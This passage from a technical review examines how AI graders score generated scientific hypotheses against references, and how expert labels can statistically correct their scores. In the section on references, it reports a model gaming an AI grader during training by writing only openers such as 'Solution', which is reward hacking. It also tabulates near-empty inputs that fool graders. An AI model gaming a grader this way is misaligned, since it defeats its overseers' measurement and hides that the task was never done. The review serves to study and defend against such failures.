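Asking the same grader several times adds even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had the small model Qwen3-1.7B judge difficult comparisons repeatedly. Its accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. For the Qwen3 models, errors on repeated votes had a correlation of at least 0.94. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than independent graders would have, possibly because all the graders used the same prompt.

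For scientific hypotheses, agreement among three frontier models is therefore much weaker evidence of a match than agreement among three independent experts. If all three models have learned the same general description that links a hypothesis to its reference, they may all accept the link for the same reason.

### Quoting evidence before scoring

Another approach is to control what a grader must do before it gives a score. Breaking the task into small judgments isn't enough. Jain and colleagues' graders judged each comment separately and wrote an analysis of it before giving a verdict, but they were still very lenient.

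Tapwal and colleagues tested a stricter grading procedure called Proof-Before-Preference. The grader first writes notes on each criterion, supported by quotations from the texts, without giving a verdict. It can't change these notes later. It then scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only the notes, and the scores determine the verdict.

This made the graders much less sensitive to labels. When shown swapped labels and then the true ones, they changed their verdicts in 5–22% of cases, down from 76–85%.

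Some of this stability probably comes from ties. The two summaries had the same content, so a tie was the right answer. Graders using locked evidence declared a tie in 82–94% of cases without labels, while graders that gave a direct verdict almost never did. The extra ties were an improvement on these pairs, but they don't show whether locked evidence helps a grader detect real differences.

The same order of work could apply to the key points of a hypothesis. The following example is an illustration and has not been tested. It uses the gel that turns heat into electricity, with its two key points of directional freezing and guanidine sulfate. For each one, the grader must quote the passage in the hypothesis that covers it and state the most important difference from the reference before it gives a verdict:

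| Key point | Passage to quote | Stated difference | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directional freezing | The step that prepares the gel by freeze-casting | A different name for much the same process | Covered |
| Guanidine sulfate | The step that chooses ions from the Hofmeister series and suggests magnesium and lithium | Names neither guanidine nor sulfate, and the series includes most common ions | Not covered |

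The Matched Score would then be 2, because the hypothesis covers one of two key points. A program could calculate the score from the verdicts, so that the grader's general impression doesn't directly affect it. The program could also check that each quotation appears in the hypothesis.

Asking the grader for a difference makes it look for more than links. But any two texts differ somewhere, so a grader that rejected every key point with a difference would reject them all. The grader needs a rule, written before it sees the hypothesis, for which differences count. For the salt, the rule might require the hypothesis to name the compound or one that would serve the same purpose.

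The chemist gave this hypothesis a 4 and accepted the Hofmeister link. The stricter procedure would therefore score it two points lower than the expert did, whereas AI graders usually score higher than experts. Quoting evidence would show that the disagreement is about the salt and not the freezing, but it can't settle whether the link should count.

### What a reference protects against

A grader given the right answer should need less knowledge of its own. *No Free Labels* (2025) collected human labels of whether language models' answers were correct, including answers to some finance questions. It found that graders agree with people more when they are given a correct reference answer written by a person.

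But a grader that has a reference may still not compare the answer with it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model being trained to solve problems, with an AI grader rewarding answers that agreed with a reference. The model stopped solving the problems and wrote only short openers such as "Solution", which the grader kept accepting.

They then tested ten near-empty answers, including a blank space, a colon and "Thought process:", on five sets of questions. The graders saw the question and the correct reference each time. For comparison, the last column gives their accuracy on VerifyBench, a standard test with real answers:

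| Grader | Near-empty answers accepted, average | Highest rate | Accuracy on real answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to resist | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

A grader's accuracy on real answers doesn't show whether it will accept near-empty ones. Qwen2.5-72B was as accurate as GPT-4o on real answers but accepted more than four times as many near-empty ones. These graders date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but testing a grader with blank answers takes so little effort that there is little reason to skip it.

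Step-by-step reasoning and a majority vote of five did not reliably help. They lowered the average for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Removing the question from the prompt worked better on some tasks. For Qwen2.5-72B, the rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school mathematics, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended reasoning. A grader that sees the question may solve it, find that its solution matches the reference, and accept the response. The Matched Score prompt gives the grader the hypothesis, the reference and its key points, so removing the research question is unlikely to offer an easy improvement there.

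Training the grader worked best. The last grader in the table was trained on 160,000 labelled examples, plus 20,000 labelled as wrong that contained only the first sentence of an answer. A similar grader trained without the extra 20,000 accepted only 1.1% of near-empty answers on average, although its highest rate was 11.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on the grading task itself. A grader of hypotheses could use broad proposals that fit many papers as the extra wrong examples, since they are a milder version of an answer with no content.

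Graders can also disregard a reference that conflicts with what they have learned. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones. For example, the reference for a question about the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon might be changed to the name of someone who never played football. A grader that follows instructions should then accept an answer that gives the new name and reject one that gives Buffon's.

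GPT-4o's grading accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the references were replaced with randomly chosen false ones. The largest losses came from graders rejecting answers that matched the false reference. Accuracy hardly changed when the new reference agreed with what a grader had already learned, so the graders could follow the instructions when there was no such conflict.

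Lee and colleagues found that detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step prompts did not solve the problem, which they call a fundamental limitation. But their results suggest that it is shrinking. GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost at most 13.8 points, compared with up to 49.3 for the ordinary version.

This failure mostly makes a grader too strict, so it can't explain the gap in the chemistry study. It could still distort a rediscovery benchmark, because important papers sometimes report results that contradict what was known. An older grader might reject a hypothesis that correctly predicted such a result. The risk is higher at the top of the Matched Score scale, where scores depend on the grader's own knowledge of chemistry.

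### Comparing outputs instead of scoring them

People and graders agree more readily on which of two ideas is closer to a reference than on how close either one is. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RE-SEARCH* with a version of Twenty Questions. A language model receives the research problem of a published paper and tries to work out the solution by asking up to 100 yes-or-no questions. After every ten questions, it writes its best guess, and three AI graders each score the guess from 1 to 10 for how much of the solution it recovers.

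For each of 498 pairs of guesses, human annotators chose the guess closer to the hidden solution or called a tie. The graders agreed with the majority of annotators on 91.2% of the pairs. In most of the other pairs, the annotators called a tie but the graders did not. When both preferred one guess, they chose the same one 97.8% of the time.

The annotators also agreed well with one another (Fleiss' kappa of 0.83). Kappa was only 0.135 in the study of research forecasts, where people had to decide whether single ideas matched papers. The tasks differ in other ways, and some of the 498 comparisons may have been easy, but people choosing the closer of two ideas avoid the hardest question, which is how close counts as a match.

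The graders in Gao and colleagues' study scored each guess separately, and the comparison with people used only which guess scored higher. The result therefore shows that absolute scores can rank guesses well, but not that the scores are neither too high nor too low.

The usual statistical model of comparisons makes the same limitation explicit. In the Bradley–Terry model, each output has a strength $s$, and the probability that the grader prefers A to B is

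$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If the grader overrates both outputs by the same amount, that amount cancels in $s_A - s_B$. So comparing outputs protects a ranking from uniform leniency but can't give an absolute score.

Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, used both methods on the same hypotheses, without asking graders to match them to a reference. Their benchmark, HypoArena, gives 15 language models the evidence from 988 cases, such as scientific studies and accident investigations, with the conclusions removed. The models propose hypotheses to explain the evidence. An AI grader compares the hypotheses in pairs, judging each pair in both orders, and scores them separately on a rubric from 1 to 5.

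The rubric scores were bunched together. In the scientific fields, 95–98% of them were 4 or higher, and the models' averages differed by less than one point in every field. The comparisons ranked the models clearly, in an order close to that of human experts, with a Kendall correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical order). In biomedicine, the correlation was only 0.53. The rubric and the comparisons also ranked the models somewhat differently, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.82 depending on the field.

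Zhong, Jiang and colleagues also entered hypotheses drawn from the original expert documents as an anonymous competitor. These hypotheses ranked fourth, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A known competitor gives the ranking a fixed point, as an anchor does for a score. For a rediscovery benchmark, a near miss would be a useful competitor. A system whose hypotheses are no closer to the reference than the near miss has not shown that it found the idea, although being closer would not prove a match.

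### When the grader becomes stricter than the experts

Changes that reduce leniency can also make a grader too strict. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write research plans and used an AI grader to reward them. For each research goal, the grader checks the plan against ten requirements taken from a published paper, such as that a method must be fully automated.

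Goel and colleagues found that the open models they could run themselves were often too lenient as graders, so they made two changes. The grader first lists the plan's weaknesses. Then, for each requirement, it lists which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan violates, and the requirement counts as satisfied only if there are no violations. The guidelines cover problems such as vagueness, overlooked flaws, weak justification and unnecessary cost. Goel and colleagues report that listing weaknesses first made the grader stricter and brought its grades closer to those of stronger graders, but they give no figures.

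Machine-learning experts were more generous, judging that plans from the original model satisfied 73.8% of the requirements and plans from the trained model 79.8%. Goel and colleagues describe the experts as generally lenient because they gave credit for a requirement if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. Under the stricter rule, Claude Sonnet 4 judged that solutions another model had summarised from the papers satisfied only 24.1% of the requirements.

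The difference between those figures doesn't measure the grader's strictness, because they concern different plans and many of the summaries were vague. A panel of three strong graders judged the same plans as the experts, using the same guidelines. Its majority verdicts agreed with the experts' at a Cohen's kappa of only 0.297, but kappa doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from strictness.

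The rule itself makes the grader likely to be strict. If a part of a plan is perfect but each of the seven checks has an independent 5% chance of wrongly finding a violation, the requirement will pass only $0.95^7$, or about 70%, of the time. The grader may still be right about many of the flaws it finds. Experts had 45 minutes to compare each pair of plans and may have overlooked some problems.

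These guidelines would also be a problem for matching hypotheses to references, because a grader that took points off for cost or weak justification would no longer measure only the match. Its scores might move closer to the chemists' without measuring relatedness any better.

Graders can err in either direction, so researchers need to remeasure both the true and false match rates on expert-labelled pairs after any change to the prompt, the model or the voting rule.

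## Correcting scores with a small set of expert labels

Even a carefully designed grader makes mistakes, but researchers can correct the overall result without changing the grader. Experts label a small sample of outputs, called the calibration set, and researchers use the differences between these labels and the grader's verdicts to adjust the figure for all the outputs. Jain and colleagues used regression to do this for 14 systems at once in their work on code comments, but simpler methods work for a single system.

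### Correcting a match rate

Suppose a grader accepts 60% of a system's hypotheses as matches. On the calibration set, it accepted 95% of the real matches and rejected 60% of the non-matches, so its specificity is 0.60. If the true share of matches is $\theta$, the share that the grader accepts is

$$\text{observed share} = \theta \times \text{true match rate} + (1-\theta)(1 - \text{specificity})$$

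Solving for $\theta$ gives the error-rate estimator:

$$\theta = \frac{\text{observed share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{true match rate} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.60 + 0.60 - 1}{0.95 + 0.60 - 1} = \frac{0.20}{0.55} \approx 36.4\%$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They also show that the raw share is too high whenever the true share is below a break-even point, which is the false match rate divided by the sum of the false match and missed match rates. That point is 0.40/0.45, or 89%, for this grader. It is only about 9% for the strict grader that Chamoun and colleagues chose for SciPaths, so that grader's raw share could easily be too low.

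The denominator is the rate at which the grader accepts real matches minus the rate at which it accepts non-matches. If it is zero, the grader accepts both equally often, and the observed share contains no information about the true one. If it is close to zero, small calibration errors change the corrected share a lot. For example, if a poor grader has a true match rate of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.40 and accepts 62% of the outputs, the corrected share is 0.02/0.10, or 20%. If the calibration set had given a specificity of 0.42, the corrected share would have been 33%, and at 0.38 it would have been zero. For the first grader, the same two-point errors change the corrected share only from 36.4% to 38.6% or 34.0%.

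Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected share. With $n$ graded outputs, $m_1$ labelled matches and $m_0$ labelled non-matches, and writing $p$ for the observed share, $q_1$ for the true match rate and $q_0$ for specificity, it is

$$\frac{1}{(q_1+q_0-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2\,q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2\,q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

With 500 graded outputs and 50 labels of each kind, the 36.4% estimate has a 95% interval of about plus or minus 18 points. Grading a million more outputs would narrow that only to plus or minus 16 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labels.

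The formula also shows how uncertain the best model's 13.3% match rate in the *Reconstruction* study is. If the grader had a true match rate of 0.90, a false match rate of 0.05 would imply that 9.8% of the hypotheses really matched, and a false match rate of 0.10 would imply 4.1%. At 0.15 the formula gives a negative share, so at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

### Correcting an average score

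A second method, prediction-powered inference, also works for graded scores. Let $G$ be the grader's score and $Y$ the expert's. The average expert score always equals the average grader score minus the average excess:

$$E[Y] = E[G] - E[G - Y]$$

The grader can score every output, so the first term is easy to estimate precisely. Only the second term requires experts. If they label a random sample of outputs, the average excess in that sample is an unbiased estimate of the average excess across all outputs, no matter how inaccurate the grader is.

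Suppose a grader's scores for 500 hypotheses on the 0 to 5 scale average 4.0, with a standard deviation of 1.0. Experts label 50 other hypotheses from the same pool, and the grader scores those 1.4 points higher than the experts on average. The differences have a standard deviation of 1.2. The corrected average is 4.0 − 1.4 = 2.6, with a 95% interval of

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1.0^2}{500} + \frac{1.2^2}{50}} \approx \pm 0.34$$

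The grader's scores may not have improved the estimate here. If the experts' own scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, the average of their 50 scores has an interval of plus or minus 0.28, which is narrower than the corrected estimate's interval. In that case, subtracting the grader's scores from the experts' scores added more noise than it removed.

A tuned version avoids this by giving the grader a weight, $\lambda$:

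$$\text{estimate} = \bar{Y}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\left(\bar{G}_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar{G}_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this is the ordinary method, and with $\lambda = 0$ it uses only the expert labels. The best $\lambda$ depends on how closely the grader's scores follow the experts'. In this example it is about 0.25, and the interval shrinks to ±0.27, so the grader's 500 scores add only as much precision as a few extra expert labels would.

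### Which method needs fewer labels

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that for yes-or-no verdicts and randomly chosen labels, prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the error-rate estimator in large samples, unless the grader is perfect. The tuned version does at least as well as the ordinary one. Their formulas give the number of expert labels needed to estimate the 36.4% in the first example to within five points, assuming the grader has scored a practically unlimited number of outputs:

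| Method | Expert labels needed |
| --- | --- |
| Experts only, no grader | about 360 |
| Error-rate estimator | about 860 |
| Prediction-powered inference | about 330 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | about 250 |

With a grader this lenient, the error-rate estimator needs more than twice as many labels as asking the experts directly.

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on human votes for which of two chatbot answers was better, using 10% of the votes as the calibration set. The 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide for the error-rate estimator, which is nearly useless because a share can only fall between 0 and 1, and 0.27 to 0.30 wide for the tuned method. But the calibration set had only 41 to 49 labels, and those labels alone would give an interval about 0.25 wide. The AI graders predicted the votes poorly, so even the best correction seems to have gained nothing from using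 their scores.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models check one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. They calculated whether calibrating the checker for the error-rate estimator would take fewer human labels than checking a random sample by hand. Calibration would have taken fewer labels for only 6 of 56 pairs of models on text questions and for none on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it checked GPT-5.5, but using it would have taken four times as many labels as checking by hand. GPT-5.5 gets most questions right, so a checker can be accurate by accepting nearly every answer.

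According to Lee and colleagues' formulas, a grader that is equally accurate on matches and non-matches must be right at least 85% of the time before the error-rate estimator can beat expert labels alone. That threshold applies when half the outputs match, and it is higher for any other share. None of the seven graders they tested on chatbot comparisons met it, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

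An important advantage of the error-rate estimator is that it still works when matches are more common in the calibration set than in the system's output. Suppose the grader from the first example scores a system with 20% real matches, and so accepts 51% of its hypotheses. Because matches are rare, the researchers have collected a calibration set in which half the hypotheses match. On that set, the grader accepts 67.5% and the experts accept 50%, an excess of 17.5 points. Prediction-powered inference subtracts this excess from 51% and gets 33.5%. The error-rate estimator gets (0.51 − 0.40)/0.55, which is the correct 20%, because it uses only the rates at which the grader accepts matches and non-matches, not how common each is in the calibration set.

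The labelled non-matches must still be as difficult as the ones the grader usually scores. A wrong-reference control supplies non-matches with little effort, but most of them are easy. If the control gives a false match rate of 1% when the real rate is 40%, the formula changes the observed 51% to 53%.

### Correcting the figure that will be reported

Correcting a grader's average score doesn't necessarily correct its pass rate. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared 33 grading set-ups with workers' ratings of AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. The workers rated 61.1% of the answers acceptable (at least 7 on a nine-point scale), while the graders passed between 3.0% and 97.9%. One grader's average score was only 0.12 points above the workers', yet it passed 78.4% of the answers because its scores clustered near the threshold.

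Lyu and Thompson then fitted a correction that predicted a worker's rating from the grader's score. It removed almost all of the average error, but the pass rate, measured as the share of corrected scores that were at least 7, was still typically off by 10.7 percentage points. Predicted ratings are closer to the middle than real ones, so too few reach a high mark. Predicting the probability of a pass instead reduced the error to 0.1 percentage points or less. For a claim such as "35% of hypotheses scored at least 3", researchers should therefore convert the scores to passes and fails first, then correct the pass rate.

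A constant estimated from the workers' ratings, without any grader, corrected the overall pass rate about as well. The corrected scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. A corrected average can therefore be accurate even when the grader's scores give almost no information about which outputs are good.

The error-rate estimator extends to graded scales, using a table of how often outputs that deserve one score get another. For the Matched Score's six levels, that means 30 error rates. Lee and colleagues simulated a six-level scale with 1,000 papers and 200 calibration labels. In the simulation, 250 papers truly belonged at the "weak accept" level. The simulated grader put 312 there, and the corrected count averaged 265. But the corrected counts had a standard deviation of about 37 across runs, so a single correction could easily have been as far off as the grader.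 Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare levels, which for the Matched Score would probably mean going back to a cut-off.

### Modelling the gap for each output

The methods so far correct a total and leave individual scores alone. Bridge, which Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, models the gap for each output. It assumes that people and the grader respond to the same underlying quality, $Z^h$, but that the grader also responds to other features of the text, $X$, such as its length:

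$$Z^{l} = \beta Z^{h} + \gamma X$$

Here $Z^l$ is the quality implied by the grader's scores, $\beta$ is how strongly $Z^l$ follows the human view, and $\gamma$ is the extra effect of each feature. To fit the model, researchers first work out how likely the grader is to give each possible score. For graders that write out their reasoning, Maia Polo and colleagues asked each one 50 times, because the probabilities after any one explanation would favour scores that fit it. They then converted the probabilities into a single value of $Z^l$ and used it, with the features, to predict human ratings. The model has separate cut-offs for people and the grader, so one can be stricter than the other.

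On two datasets, the model fitted with 20 to 320 human labels and no extra features predicted human ratings better than the raw scores of six graders did. Adding the features to the model showed that all six graders rated long answers lower than people did, relative to short ones. Graders have a reputation for rewarding length, so the direction of a bias on one task is a poor guide to its direction on another.

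For generated hypotheses, the features could include clarity and breadth. If the gap were largest for unclear hypotheses, experts might be taking off points for poor clarity, or the AI grader might be lenient, since a vague hypothesis is easier for a lenient grader to match. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that the estimated effects are associations rather than causes, and can mislead if the model leaves out an important feature.

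### How many labels, and which ones

Arawjo's evalstats, a free Python package, applies prediction-powered inference to small studies. It reports no corrected results with fewer than 15 labelled items, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends at least 30 for each system. The minimum of 15 is partly a judgment call, informed by simulations and by earlier evidence that the method performs poorly with very few labels.

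The value of the grader depends on its squared correlation with the experts, $\rho^2$. If experts have labelled $N_{\text{lab}}$ of $N$ items, the tuned method is about as precise as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - N_{\text{lab}}/N\right)}$$

expert labels alone. With 50 labels out of 550 items, a $\rho^2$ of 0.4 makes them worth about 79, and a $\rho^2$ of 0.2 makes them worth 61. Arawjo recommends aiming for at least 0.4 and not using a grader below about 0.2.

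Few graders of scientific ideas would reach the higher threshold. In Bao and colleagues' survey of scientists, the graders' correlations were at most 0.35, so their $\rho^2$ was at most 0.12. The best graders in the IdeaScientist evaluation reached a correlation of 0.59, or 0.35 when squared. Those graders all judged quality without a reference. Matching against a reference may be easier, but that needs to be checked.

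Arawjo also recommends drawing the labelled items at random and using only other items to adjust the grader's prompt. If the prompt is adjusted on the labelled items, the grader will make fewer mistakes on them than on other items, so the correction will be too small.

Scores still need correcting when an AI grader agrees closely with experts. In Arawjo's simulations, tests on raw scores from biased graders often found differences between equally good systems. With five-point ratings, this happened most when the standard measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range many researchers would call almost perfect. This is probably because even a small bias looks statistically significant when a grader has little random error.

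### When the correction fails

Every correction depends on the calibration set representing the outputs being corrected. The chemistry study's expert labels could correct only GPT-4o's scores for the hypotheses it scored highest, because the experts saw no others. Selection alone could have raised those scores by about 0.73 points, and subtracting that much from GPT-4o's average for all hypotheses would make the average too low even if GPT-4o were not lenient.

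Researchers can still label more of the high scorers if they record each output's chance of being chosen and weight the labels accordingly. Choi and colleagues did something similar by grouping a model's answers by its confidence and checking a random sample from each group. With 200 checks, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.6 points when every group got the same number of checks and 2.5 points when larger groups got more. The same design would work with groups based on the grader's score, as long as every group includes some labels.

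Calibration sets from another field or another system cause a different problem, because the grader's error rates may change. Fiedler measured this for Mistral Large as a grader of exam answers by two small models. The difference between its true match rate and its false match rate (here, for correct and incorrect answers) was 0.40 for Gemma 3's answers in mathematics but only 0.09 in biology. For Qwen 2.5's biology answers it was 0.38. In biology, Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The estimates of its lead were:

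| Method | Estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw grader verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Error-rate estimator, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Error-rate estimator, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the same error rates for both models made the result much worse than the raw one, because the correction divides by a small number, which magnifies any mismatch. Separate error rates removed the confident mistake but left an interval too wide to use. Only the tuned method got the direction right, and its interval still narrowly missed the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting how well the grader separates right from wrong for each system, and making weaker claims when it does so poorly or unevenly. This does not guarantee a correct result. In mathematics,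 the grader's performance on the two models did not differ significantly, yet shared error rates gave Qwen 2.5 a confident 8.9-point lead over a model that was practically its equal.

A correction that uses labels for each system can remove favouritism even if its cause is unknown. Arawjo gives an example with simulated data, in which a student is building an AI tool for practising job interviews. A new prompt improves the tool's written feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but makes it shorter. The grader rewards length, so its scores show almost no difference (−0.08 points). The student labels 15 random items from each version without knowing which version they came from. The corrected difference is 1.43 points, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32. The grader's agreement with the student's labels was 0.83, which did not reveal the problem.

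Finally, the experts may be unreliable. Random errors in their graded scores average out and only widen the interval, but systematic errors bias the corrected result. Choi and colleagues show that researchers can correct for experts' errors too, if they know the experts' error rates and if the experts and the grader err independently. Independence is doubtful for scientific hypotheses. In the hydrogel case, the chemist accepted the same kind of loose link that a lenient grader would, and if both make that mistake on the same outputs, comparing their scores will not reveal it.

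### What a corrected score means

All these methods move the grader's scores onto the experts' scale. They don't show why the two scales differed.

Suppose a grader and an expert each judge the same 100 hypotheses. Both accept 28, both reject 60, and the grader alone accepts the other 12. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the 12-point excess from the grader's 40% and gets 28%. The error-rate estimator treats the expert's verdicts as the truth, so the grader's true match rate is 1 and its specificity is 60/72, or 0.83. This estimator also gives 28%.

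These numbers could mean that only 28 hypotheses match their references and the grader was lenient about 12 others, or that all 40 match and the expert rejected 12 because they were unclear. In the second case, the grader made no mistakes, but its false match rate on the calibration set would still be 17%, and both corrections would remove 12 real matches. More labels of the same kind would make the 28% more precise without showing which explanation is correct. Lyu and Thompson acknowledge the same limit in their data, where each answer has one worker's rating and a disagreement could be the fault of the worker, the grader or both.

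The corrected share, 28%, may still be the right figure to report if the goal is to estimate how many hypotheses an expert would accept as useful matches, since it is correct for that purpose under both explanations. It is a correct estimate of how many hypotheses contain the same idea as the reference only under the first explanation.

The choice of labels therefore determines what the corrected score means. In the earlier example, the grader's average of 4.0 was 1.4 points above the experts', which gave a corrected score of 2.6. Suppose the experts rate the same 50 hypotheses again, but only for shared key points and under the grader's rules, and the gap falls to 0.6. The corrected score for relatedness would then be 3.4, and the other 0.8 points of the original gap would reflect clarity, usefulness or a stricter reading of the scale. Even the remaining 0.6 would count as leniency only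 if the experts had recognised every real link.
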